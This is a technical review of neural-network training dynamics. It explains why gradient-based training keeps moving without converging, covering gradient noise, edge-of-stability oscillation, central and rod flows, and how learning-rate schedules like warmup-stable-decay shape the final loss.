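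Gradient noise alone can produce this constant speed. Kunin and colleagues model the loss near the end of training as a quadratic bowl and derive

average squared step length = η²σ²/(1 − β²)

where β is the momentum coefficient and the noise σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. The full-batch gradient does not appear in the formula. They estimated the noise from one setting of ResNet-18 and used it to predict the step lengths at others. The predictions matched closely for learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, batches of 32 to 1,024 images and momentum from 0.8 to 0.99. Continued movement is therefore no evidence of a large full-batch gradient. The same movement would occur around a minimum if the batch gradients did not vanish there.

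Ten epochs are also too few to show whether the weights would keep moving farther away without limit. In a direction where the loss is flat, only weight decay pulls them back. With the ResNet settings, it removes about one ten-millionth of the displacement per step, so its effect becomes noticeable only after about 10 million steps, or 2,000 epochs. The distance could grow throughout the experiment and still level off much later.

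In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2021) found that the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD spread more slowly late in training than in an ordinary random walk. Within windows of 1,000 steps, they measured how the squared distance between the weights at two steps grew as a power of the number of steps between them. The exponent is 1 for an ordinary random walk. Early in training, it was above 1 over longer intervals. In ResNet-14 with a learning rate of 0.1, it settled at 0.78 after about 21,000 steps. Ten times as many steps then took the weights about 2.5 times as far, compared with 3.2 times in an ordinary random walk.

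The weights were still moving slowly in a run of 5,000 epochs. With learning rates below 0.05, the networks did not reach this phase within 500 epochs. Chen and colleagues used a different dataset from Kunin and colleagues, much shorter windows and no momentum, so the two sets of exponents are hard to compare. In both experiments, though, the weights kept moving long after performance had stabilized.

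### Invariant measures

The distribution of the weights can stay fixed even though nearly every step changes the weights. Mathematicians call such a distribution an invariant measure. For example, gradient descent on w²/2 with learning rate η = 2 changes w to −w at each step. If half of a large number of copies are at 1 and half at −1, each step swaps the two halves and leaves the distribution unchanged.

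Noise can produce the same balance with smaller steps. If g is the batch gradient, a step of plain SGD changes the loss, up to second order, by an expected

−η‖∇f‖² + (η²/2) × expected value of g·Hg

The slope of the loss gives the first term, which lowers the loss. The curvature along the step gives the second, which usually raises it. Under an invariant distribution the average loss cannot change, so the two must cancel:

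average of ‖∇f‖² = (η/2) × average of g·Hg

If η = 0.1, the full-batch gradient norm is 0.7 and the batch gradients have norm 2.7, a curvature of about 1.3 along a typical step is enough to cancel all the progress. Zhang and colleagues derive a relation of this kind and use a simplified form to connect the gradient norm with sharpness and noise, though they describe this part of their argument as heuristic.

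If the noise and curvature stayed the same, the relation would imply smaller gradients at smaller learning rates. In the ImageNet runs the gradients were larger, but the noise and sharpness had also increased, which can reverse the effect. The relation applies only once the loss has levelled off, and at the smaller learning rates the loss had not always levelled off by epoch 90.

Measurements by Tran and colleagues fit this picture. After each step, they used a fresh batch to estimate the slope of the loss in the direction the weights had just moved. Standard proofs for smooth losses rely on this slope being negative on average, so that the loss is still falling at the end of a step. They found that it was positive in every network they trained except GPT-2 on its original dataset, and it became positive for GPT-2 too when they shuffled the data or used a different text collection.

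On a quadratic loss, the change over a step depends on the average of the slopes at its start and end. If the loss does not change on average, the downward slope at the start of a typical step must be matched by an equal upward slope at the end, so the step goes down one side of a valley and part of the way up the other. While the loss is still falling, as it was in many of these runs, the slope at the end can still be upward, but it must be smaller than the downward slope at the start.

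### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove, mostly by simple addition, that the average change in loss per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The changes over n steps add up to the difference between the final and initial loss, so if the loss stays within a fixed range, their average is at most the size of that range divided by n. The random choice of batches adds an error of order 1/√n.

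This calculation does not use the gradient. The same reasoning applies to any bounded quantity, and to an update rule that never improves the network. It is harder to prove that the loss stays bounded without assuming that it is smooth, and the proof relies on weight decay to do so.

For networks without normalization, the theorem requires very small starting weights. With ReLU activations, inputs of length at most 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, its conditions imply that no output ever exceeds about 0.00007. Such a network assigns almost equal probability to every class throughout training, so it cannot learn to classify anything.

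The version for batch normalization, which rescales signals using the average and spread of each batch, avoids this problem if the last layer is normalized. However, the proof then shows only that the loss is at most four times the batch size divided by the strength of the weight decay, which is about 10 million for batches of 256 and a decay of 0.0001. After 450,000 steps, the bound on the average change is still in the thousands, while real losses on ImageNet are below 10, so the theorem does not predict when a real loss curve will flatten.

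It also does not show that the weights approach a single invariant distribution. If the update is continuous and the weights stay in a bounded region, a further theorem guarantees that some sequence of stopping times gives distributions that approach an invariant one. Other stopping times could give a different limit, and even if there were only one limit, the loss under it could be high.

### Held-out performance without convergence

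Many proofs that a trained network will do well on new data assume that training ends at a fixed point. They compare the final weights after training on two datasets that differ in a single example. If both networks have nearly the same loss on every possible example, the algorithm is stable and cannot depend too heavily on its particular training data.

This comparison breaks down when the weights never settle, because even a tiny change in the data can send them along a completely different path. Chandramoorthy and colleagues compare long-run average losses instead. Let b be the largest difference that replacing one training example can make to the long-run average loss on any example. With n training examples and a loss between 0 and M, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

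held-out loss ≤ training loss + b + 2(nb + M)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where both losses are also long-run averages. Take the error rate, for which M = 1, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If b = 1/n, the held-out error is at most about 2.4 percentage points above the training error. If b = 0.001, the bound rises to 62 points and is nearly useless.

The weights may follow entirely different paths for the two training sets, as long as the average losses are similar. Chandramoorthy and colleagues assume that these averages do not depend on the starting weights, but they note that this assumption can fail at small learning rates, when different runs settle around different minima.

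Chandramoorthy and colleagues also prove that b is small when the influence of earlier losses on later ones fades quickly. The proof applies to a simplified random process in which the next loss depends only on the current one. Losses in real training do not behave this way, because the same loss can occur at many different weights. They therefore treat the connection as a rule of thumb and test it on CIFAR-10.

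The experiments trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 with between 0 and 50% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, using a constant learning rate of 0.01 and averaging the losses over 1,200 epochs. For VGG16, b was estimated from 45 pairs of runs on slightly different training sets. Both the estimate and the test error increased with the share of wrong labels. For ResNet-18, the gap between training and test loss was largest at intermediate levels of label noise. Successive test losses were also most strongly correlated at those levels, as the rule of thumb predicts.

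These experiments cover only five levels of label noise, and the wrong labels could have caused both the larger gap and the stronger correlation. The estimates of b may also include ordinary variation between runs, because two runs of finite length can have different average losses even on identical data.

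## Oscillation without random noise

Gradient noise can keep the weights moving around a minimum. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, but it can still fail to settle when the learning rate is too large for the curvature of the loss.

### The stability limit

The loss f(w) = ½Sw² has curvature S everywhere. Its gradient is Sw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηS. The weight converges to zero if η is below 2/S and diverges if η is above 2/S. With S = 100 the limit is η = 0.02. At η = 0.019 each step multiplies w by −0.9, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it is left. At η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps w is 117 times as large. In both cases w jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step.

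On a quadratic loss with many weights, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows this rule separately. Gradient descent therefore diverges if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, exceeds 2/η, even if all the other eigenvalues are small. Cohen and colleagues prove that standard momentum raises this limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the usual β = 0.9. With the same β, Nesterov's variant lowers it to about 1.36/η.

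If the loss is not quadratic, the curvature changes as the weights move away, so exceeding the limit does not have to end in divergence. The loss 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂ from the first section shows why. The sum of its two weights, s = θ₁ + θ₂, follows a rule of its own:

s ← s − 100η·sin s

The difference θ₁ − θ₂, measured from π, follows the same rule. With η = 0.01, s goes from 1 to 0.16 to 0.0007, and the weights settle at a minimum, where the loss is −100. With η = 0.04, each step multiplies a small s by about −3, so s cannot settle at zero. It also cannot grow without limit, because the sine is never larger than 1. If s starts between −π and π, a step that crosses zero lands at most 2.56 beyond it, so s stays between −π and π.

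The pattern is simplest at η = 0.025, where s ends up alternating between 1.13 and −1.13. The loss is then −42.6 and the gradient norm is 90 at every step, so the loss curve is flat without any noise or averaging, even though the loss is 57 above its minimum.

### Sharpness in full-batch training

Cohen and colleagues trained eleven networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and their activations included both smooth functions and ReLUs. They also ran tests on a transformer language model, deep linear networks, a one-dimensional regression problem and three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10.

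In nearly all of these runs, the sharpness rose steadily while it was below 2/η, which the researchers call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above 2/η for most of the remaining run, a regime they named the edge of stability. In one run with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction once the sharpness passed 2/η = 200. The loss kept falling for about 200 steps while the oscillation was small, then spiked. After that, it jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches and did not diverge.

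The learning rate, not just the shape of the loss, determines where the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near 300. With cross-entropy, the sharpness typically drops at the very end of training, because the loss flattens out once the network is confident about every example. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. Nobody has yet explained why it rises during training.

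These runs fall outside the standard descent guarantee, which requires a fixed smoothness constant L and a learning rate η below 2/L. If the sharpness along the path is 2/η or slightly more, L must be at least that large, and the guaranteed decrease in the loss is zero or negative. Choosing a smaller η does not help much, because the sharpness then rises to the new, higher value of 2/η.

A small enough learning rate would satisfy the theorem but make training much slower. Cohen and colleagues followed a VGG network along gradient flow and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, η would have to be less than 0.0009, and training to 99% accuracy would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. They also tried resetting η to one over the current sharpness at every step, which guarantees that the loss decreases each time. This did clearly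 worse than keeping η at one over the initial sharpness, even though the constant rate often made the loss go up.

### Self-stabilization

A quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence above 2/η, so it cannot explain why these runs survive. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in the next term of the expansion. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from a midpoint w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

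∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness at the midpoint and ∇S is its gradient. The second term makes the weights jump back and forth. The third depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides and does not cancel. Since each step goes against the gradient, this term moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and it does so more strongly the larger the oscillation is.

A loss with two weights is enough to see the whole cycle:

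f(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y

This is a valley along the line x = 0. Its floor slopes down as y increases, and the curvature across it is y, so going downhill leads into ever steeper walls. With η = 0.02, for which the limit is 100, the updates are

x ← (1 − 0.02y)x
y ← y + 0.01(1 − x²)

While x is small, y rises by about 0.01 per step. Once y is above 100, x grows in size. At y = 102, for example, each step multiplies x by −1.04, so its size doubles about every 18 steps. When x exceeds 1 in size, y starts to fall, and at x = 3 it falls by 0.08 per step. Eventually y drops below 100. At y = 98, each step multiplies x by −0.96, so the oscillation shrinks, and then y can rise again.

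The two forces balance when x alternates between 1 and −1 and y stays at 100. The gradient norm is then 100, although the slope of the valley floor is only 0.5. Almost all of the gradient points across the valley and produces a jump that the next step reverses.

For a general loss, let a = −∇f·∇S, the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let b = ‖∇S‖². The balance is then at x² = 2a/b. The weights of a large network can still make progress in all other directions, so the loss keeps falling. Damian and colleagues prove that the weights stay close to the path of gradient descent constrained to sharpness of at most 2/η, and that the oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss. They checked the predictions on two small image classifiers and a small transformer.

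Their theorem assumes progressive sharpening and only one eigenvalue near the limit, but in practice several often reach it. The result holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√a), too few to prove convergence. It also requires the third derivative of the loss to change slowly, which it did not do in some of their experiments, especially with logistic loss.

The formula for the balance also implies that the oscillation dies out as the valley floor levels off. If the slope of the floor in the two-weight example is 0.005 instead of 0.5, the balance is at x = 0.1 and the gradient norm is 10, so making the slope a hundred times smaller reduces the gradient norm only tenfold. Training at the edge of stability can therefore keep the gradient from becoming small for a long time, but it doesn't rule out a small gradient eventually.

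A small example in *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* does reach a minimum. It fits the value 0 with the loss (θ₁·tanh θ₂)², starting from θ₁ = 13 and θ₂ = 0.01 with η = 2/150. The minimum next to the starting point has a sharpness of 338, above the limit of 150. Gradient descent moves along the valley to smaller θ₁ and converges where the sharpness is about 150. Without the tanh, gradient descent diverges. The tanh flattens the walls of the valley, which limits how far the weights can jump.

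### The central flow

The individual jumps become chaotic when several eigenvalues are near the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path. Averaging the gradient over the oscillation removes the term in x and leaves the one in x². With one eigenvalue at the limit, this gives the central flow:

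dw/dt = −η(∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

Here σ² is the average of x². The researchers infer it from the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, rather than deriving it from the individual jumps. Only σ² = 2a/b has this effect. With this value, the flow is gradient flow with the component along ∇S removed. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimization problem at every moment. When no eigenvalue is at the limit, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

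The loss along the central flow never rises, even when the actual loss oscillates. The flow also gives the actual loss, which is σ²/η above the loss on the valley floor. By the same approximation, the oscillation adds about 4σ²/η² to the squared gradient norm, or 4/η times what it adds to the loss. With η = 0.01, an oscillation that raises the loss by only 0.001 adds 0.4 to the squared norm, so the gradient norm is at least about 0.63.

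Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on several architectures, including a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached that value at about step 3,600. The actual weights stayed close to the central flow, while gradient flow drifted further and further away from them. The central flow also predicted the average loss, the average squared gradient norm and the size of the oscillation along each of three directions.

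The fit gets worse as η increases. On some problems, the terms that the expansion leaves out cause small errors in the predicted size of the oscillation, and these errors add up over a long run. Large spikes in the loss can also make the prediction less accurate. Both effects are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

### Derivations and rival models from 2026

The central flow rests on an informal argument. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for a limit in which the flow becomes exact. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, and εh adds a slight slope along the floor. As ε goes to zero, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of h along the part of the floor where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

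Each jump across the valley takes one step, each cycle of self-stabilization takes about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow can leave out the jumps and the cycles because both are much faster than the movement it describes.

Berthier calls his results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of an expansion without bounding the error. The method also assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the stability limit, an assumption that can fail in artificial examples. In the two-weight loss above, if x starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and nothing stops y from rising past 100. Berthier's example prevents this by adding a slight slope across the valley. It also adds a cubic term, which makes the cycles die down as they do in real networks.

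*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) keeps more of the detail than the central flow does. It follows the midpoint of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The size changes according to dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x, so the oscillation grows when the sharpness S is above the limit 2/η and shrinks when S is below it. The midpoint moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the jump. The sharpness then settles near 2/η without any rule that forces it to. The model also reproduces the overshoot when a run first reaches the limit, which the central flow smooths away.

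Edge Flow also takes less computation to simulate than the central flow. In its coarsest version, a step takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent, while the central flow requires computing the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and solving an optimization problem. Some error remains in the timing and height of the spikes, which Marion attributes to the finite steps of the simulation. The derivation neglects interactions between the three quantities, and Marion leaves open when this is justified.

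*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, whose midpoint and extent change smoothly. One of its test cases is a loss whose curvature decreases away from the centre, such as 55w² − 2.5w⁴. With η = 0.02, the curvature at w = 0 is 110, which is above the stability limit of 2/η = 100, so a small w grows. But at w = 1 the gradient is 100 and the step is 2, so the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Rod Flow gives this amplitude correctly. The central flow cannot describe this case, because the sharpness at the midpoint stays above the limit.

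Regis and Chewi designed the model for the steady phase of a run, not for the turbulent start of the oscillation, where Marion showed that it misses the self-stabilization. Their later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), corrects an error in the original equations, and the new version follows the weights through that phase as well. It also shows that averaging Rod Flow over the cycles of self-stabilization gives the central flow.

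Both flows follow from a function of two points that Litman introduced earlier in 2026, the edge coupling:

f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

The gradient of the edge coupling is zero exactly when one step of full-batch gradient descent takes w to w′ and the next takes w′ back to w. If w and w′ are the same, w is an ordinary stationary point of f. If they differ, the weights alternate between them, as they do between 1 and −1 in the last example. The edge coupling thus extends the idea of a stationary point to runs that repeat every two steps.

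### Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by √s, so the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian rescaled in the same way. If s changes slowly, the limit on this curvature follows from the limit for momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, Adam multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 when adding it to the average m, which raises the limit from 3.8/η to 38/η. Regis and Chewi cite earlier experiments in which Adam also trained at the edge of stability.

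Adam has a second way to regain stability. A strong oscillation produces large gradients, which increase s and shorten the steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. It shows that the oscillation adjusts the step sizes to the local curvature and steers the weights towards regions where the method can take larger steps. Regis and Chewi extended both kinds of flow to Adam and AdamW. In a test with AdamW on a small fully connected network, both followed the weights more closely than a flow without oscillation. All of these results are for full-batch training.

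### Batches

With SGD, the sharpness of the full-batch loss usually stays below 2/η, and it is lower for smaller batches. This is because each step has to be stable on the loss of its own batch. Suppose one example has the loss 50x² and another has 50y². Their average has a sharpness of 50, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.04. But if each batch contains one example, every step multiplies either x or y by 1 − 100η, and SGD is stable only up to η = 0.02.

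Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that takes this into account, which they call Batch Sharpness:

average of g·H_B g / average of ‖g‖²

where g is the batch gradient and H_B is the Hessian of that batch's loss. In the example it is 100. In their experiments on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it rose to 2/η and stayed there for all the batch sizes they tried. A run of unusually sharp batches sometimes caused a sudden spike in the loss, after which the sharpness fell and began to rise again.

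Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculate how far the full-batch sharpness stays below the limit. Noise along the sharpest direction, with variance σᵤ², adds η²σᵤ² to the average of x² at every step. For the oscillation to keep a constant size, the sharpness must be low enough to shrink it by the same amount, which puts it below 2/η by

ηbσᵤ²/(4a)

In the valley example, where a = ½ and b = 1, noise of variance 20 lowers the sharpness from 100 to 99.8. Halving the batch size doubles both the variance and this drop in sharpness. Liao and colleagues report good agreement with measurements on CIFAR-10 for three types of network. The formula treats the size of the oscillation and the sharpness as independent. The accompanying theorem again covers only one eigenvalue near the limit and a limited number of steps.

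SGD also oscillates far below the stability limit if the batch gradients do not vanish at the minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that in any oscillating run, the average of g·Hg is about 2/η times ‖∇f‖², where H is the full-batch Hessian. The previous section derived the same balance for weights with an invariant distribution. This balance shows that the weights are oscillating, but not whether noise or excessive curvature is the cause.

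Changing the settings during a run can show whether noise or curvature is causing the oscillation. If noise is the cause, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch widens the oscillation, which quickly settles again. If the run is at the edge of stability, the same change makes the loss shoot up before the weights reach a flatter region. Andreyev and Beneventano used this test on small networks and found that noise drove the oscillation during most of training, and curvature did so only once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. The ImageNet runs with large gradients also had greater sharpness at smaller learning rates, as expected near a stability limit, but without this test their gradient norms cannot show how much of the movement curvature causes.

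## How the learning rate affects the final loss and gradient

A flat loss curve often drops sharply as soon as the learning rate is lowered, so the weights cannot have been at a minimum. Gradient noise alone can cause both the plateau and the drop, even on a very simple loss.

### The noise floor

Take the loss f(w) = ½Sw² again, with curvature S, and suppose that each batch gradient is Sw plus random noise of variance σ². One step of SGD is then

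w ← (1 − ηS)w − η × noise

The factor 1 − ηS pulls w towards the minimum, while the noise adds a variance of η²σ² at every step. The variance V of w stops changing when V = (1 − ηS)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = ησ²/(S(2 − ηS))

The expected loss is ½SV, so SGD levels off above the minimum by

excess loss = ησ²/(2(2 − ηS))

This value, called the noise floor, is about 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01 when S = σ = 1. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) uses the same example and notes that the floor rises steeply near the stability limit, η = 2/S. At η = 1.9, the floor is 9.5.

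When η is small, the floor is about ησ²/4 whatever the curvature. In a steeper direction the weight stays closer to the minimum, but the same distance adds more loss. The floors of separate directions add up, so the loss of a network with many noisy directions can level off far above its minimum.

A lower floor takes longer to reach. If w starts at 10, where the loss is 50, the expected loss comes within 0.002 of its floor after about 50 steps at η = 0.1 and about 500 steps at η = 0.01. Starting at η = 0.1 and then switching to η = 0.01 is therefore faster than using the smaller rate throughout. After the switch, the expected loss falls from 0.026 to 0.003 in 200 steps. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) studies this trade-off for quadratic losses with many directions. Doubling the batch size halves the floor, while momentum speeds up the approach but raises the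 floor.

Lowering η helps in this example because SGD multiplies the noise by η. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that if something else added noise of a fixed variance ω² to the weights at every step, the floor would be ω²/(2η(2 − ηS)), which grows without limit as η goes to zero.

The result also changes if the noise fades near the minimum, as it does in networks that fit all their training data. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) models the noise variance as proportional to ‖∇f‖^(2α). With α = 0, the noise is constant and the floor is proportional to η. With α = 1, the noise vanishes at the minimum, and SGD can reach it without learning-rate decay. For α between 0 and 1, the floor is proportional to η^(1/(1−α)). On one real task, α was measured at about 0.56, which makes the floor proportional to about η^2.3. A learning rate ten times smaller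 would then lower the floor by a factor of nearly 200.

### What one smaller step guarantees

The paper that reports gradient measurements for ResNet-101 on ImageNet also proves that lowering the learning rate can reduce the expected loss for more general loss functions. Suppose the weights follow an invariant distribution at learning rate η, and their average squared gradient is not zero. Then there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that one step with any learning rate below cη lowers the expected loss.

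The reason is easiest to see on a quadratic loss. Under an invariant distribution, the slope lowers the expected loss by ηA at each step, where A is the average of ‖∇f‖², and the curvature raises it by the same amount. At a new learning rate η′, the first effect scales with η′ and the second with η′², so the expected loss changes by

−η′A(1 − η′/η)

which is negative for every η′ below η. In the example with S = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, A is about 0.053. A single step at η′ = 0.05 then lowers the expected loss by 0.0013, or 5% of the noise floor. On other losses the curvature varies along the step, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if η′ is small enough.

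The guarantee covers only that one step. Afterwards the weights no longer follow the old distribution, and the theorem does not give the loss they settle at next. In the ImageNet runs, smaller learning rates came with more noise and greater sharpness, which could cancel some of the gain. The theorem also assumes a network with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks such as ResNet-101.

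### Rivers and valleys

A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule is built around the late drop. It raises the learning rate during a short warmup, keeps it constant for most of the run, and lowers it towards zero over roughly the last 10 to 20% of the steps. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually along half a cosine wave, so developers have to choose the length of the run in advance. With WSD they can extend the constant phase and start the decay whenever they need a finished model.

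Under WSD, the loss stays above that of a cosine run for most of training, then drops below it during the decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that the loss falls much faster as soon as the decay begins.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the loss curve by comparing the loss surface to a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, called the river. Formally, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. A large learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also throws them up the valley sides. Lowering the rate lets the weights sink to the floor.

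For example, take f(x, y) = ½x² − 0.01y, with noise of variance 1 in the x direction only. The river is the line x = 0. Each step lowers the river part of the loss by 0.0001η, while the noise in x adds the floor calculated above. Starting from x = y = 0, the expected losses are:

| Run | River part | Height above the river | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps at η = 0.1 | −0.0200 | 0.0263 | 0.0063 |
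| 2,000 steps at η = 0.01 | −0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 2,000 steps at η = 0.1, then 200 at η = 0.01 | −0.0202 | 0.0029 | −0.0173 |

After 2,000 steps the slow run has the lower loss, although the fast run has moved ten times as far along the river. The 200 steps at the lower rate then reduce the loss as much as another 2,400 steps at η = 0.1 would have.

Wen and colleagues prove a general version for d weights. After k steps at a constant η, the expected loss is approximately the loss on the river after time ηk plus (d − 1)ησ²/2. During the decay, the second term shrinks at least in proportion to the current learning rate. For a straight valley with quadratic sides, the noise-floor formula gives half as much, (d − 1)ησ²/4, which is also proportional to η.

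The theorem for SGD assumes that the river is straight, that the noise is equally strong in every direction across the valley, and that there is no noise along the river. It also assumes that the gradient norm stays above some positive level everywhere near the river, so the model contains no stationary point. The theory therefore explains how the loss responds to the learning rate, but not why the gradient persists.

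Wen and colleagues use a toy language to explain where such valleys come from. In it, a model predicts a person's name from their city. At the best weights, the total curvature of the loss for one city is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. If two names are equally common, this is 0.5. If one name has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.02. Predictable text would therefore create the flat directions and ambiguous text the steep ones. In their experiments with this language, the model learned the predictable cities while the learning rate was constant and improved on the ambiguous ones as it decayed.

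### Tests of the river-valley picture

Wen and colleagues tested the valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate, saved the weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be between two points on opposite sides of a valley. They then trained from the 20-billion-token weights for another 5 billion tokens with a decaying rate. The loss fell smoothly along the line from the weights at the start of the decay to those at the end.

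This agrees with the picture, but a round bowl with no river would give the same result. SGD at a constant learning rate would scatter the weights around the bowl's minimum, and the expected excess loss halfway between two independent positions would be half that at either one.

In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the test on a language model with 160 million weights and a small image classifier with 334,000. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10 without letting it fit the data perfectly. Both models gave the same two shapes. Since the pattern also appears in an image classifier, ambiguous language cannot be its only source.

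They also found evidence that the weights move differently in the two phases. Curvature was higher along the main direction of movement early in the decay than along the main direction late in the constant phase, as expected if the weights were sinking down the sides. Sharpness also rose as the learning rate fell, which matches the behaviour at the edge of stability. A decay therefore both reduces the noise and lets the weights enter steeper regions of the surface.

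*AMUSE* (2026) summarizes more direct evidence that most of the useful progress in training comes from movement along the flat directions. When researchers restricted each update to the few steepest directions, the training loss did not fall enough, while updates restricted to the remaining directions were still effective.

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared different shapes of learning-rate decay. They trained a language model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero along different curves over another 6,600 steps. The held-out loss closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve, but its final value differed between curves.

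To find out why, they repeated each decay with the data in different orders and averaged the final weights of the resulting models. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer produced models that differed more from one another, but whose averaged weights had a lower loss, than schedules that lowered it early. The best single models came from schedules in between, such as one that cut the rate to 70% at once and then lowered it linearly. This fits the river-valley picture, which predicts a compromise between moving further along the river and settling closer to it.

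In a separate test, Dremov and colleagues ran four decays from the same starting weights on different data and averaged the resulting models. The averaged model was better than the individual models but worse than a single run of 52,800 steps that used the same total computation and data.

Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, extended the theory to full-batch gradient descent with momentum. They proved that the stability limit for quadratic losses also roughly holds in a river valley. If momentum is a running average of the gradient, the largest usable learning rate is about 19 times as high with β = 0.9 as without momentum. At the same learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along a flat river, so it helps by allowing a larger rate. They confirmed the predicted relation for SGD with momentum on a small language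 model trained on children's stories, and found a similar trend with Adam.

Lu and colleagues' proof applies only if the river is almost perfectly straight. Together, its conditions require κ, the constant that limits how quickly the river can turn, to be below 10⁻⁷³. They say they chose the exponents behind these conditions for convenience and did not try to optimize them. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem is that the result applies to real networks.

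### Convex theory predicts similar curves

The late drop in the loss can occur without a winding valley, even when the loss is convex. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) calculated a known bound for SGD on convex losses with kinks at each step of the WSD and cosine schedules. The resulting curves closely resembled the held-out loss of a language model with 210 million weights, including the drop at the end of WSD.

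The earlier example of gradient descent on |x| shows this effect without any noise. With η = 0.1, the loss stays at 0.05. Cutting η to 0.02 lowers the loss to 0.01, but the gradient norm is still 1.

If each schedule uses its best peak learning rate, the expected loss after T steps exceeds the minimum by at most a multiple of DG/√T, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum and G is the typical length of a batch gradient. The multiple grows roughly as √(ln T) at a constant rate but stays bounded if the rate decays over a fixed share of the run. For T = 100,000, the multiple is about 3.6 at a constant rate, 2.7 with a linear decay over the last 20% of the run, and 2 with a linear decay over the whole run.

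The drop is clearly visible in the bound only if G does not shrink during training. When Schaipp and colleagues made G shrink as 1/√t or 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the sudden drop disappeared. This fits networks whose gradients stay large. But G measures batch gradients, which include noise, so the drop would look the same whether or not the full-batch gradient had vanished.

The theory also predicts that the best peak rate for a linear decay over the whole run is about twice the best rate for WSD with a 20% decay. Schaipp and colleagues found almost exactly this relation in a language model with 124 million weights. At those rates, the final held-out loss was 2.954 with the full linear decay and 2.966 with WSD.

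According to the theory, extending a run from 50,000 to 100,000 steps called for cutting the constant learning rate to 52.5% of its original value. This cut lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged, an improvement that would otherwise have taken about 6,000 extra steps.

However, the bound applies to SGD on convex losses, whereas the language models used AdamW and their losses are not convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the match is so good. Belloni and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At nearly every point they tested along their runs, following the negative gradient led towards the final weights, as it would on a convex loss. Tran and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2, but they used the final weights of a different run as the reference point.

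The convex bound and the river-valley picture are compatible, since both can correctly describe the valley ½x² − 0.01y, which is convex. Because a convex loss can produce the same curve, the curve's shape is not evidence that the river winds or that the surface around it is rugged.

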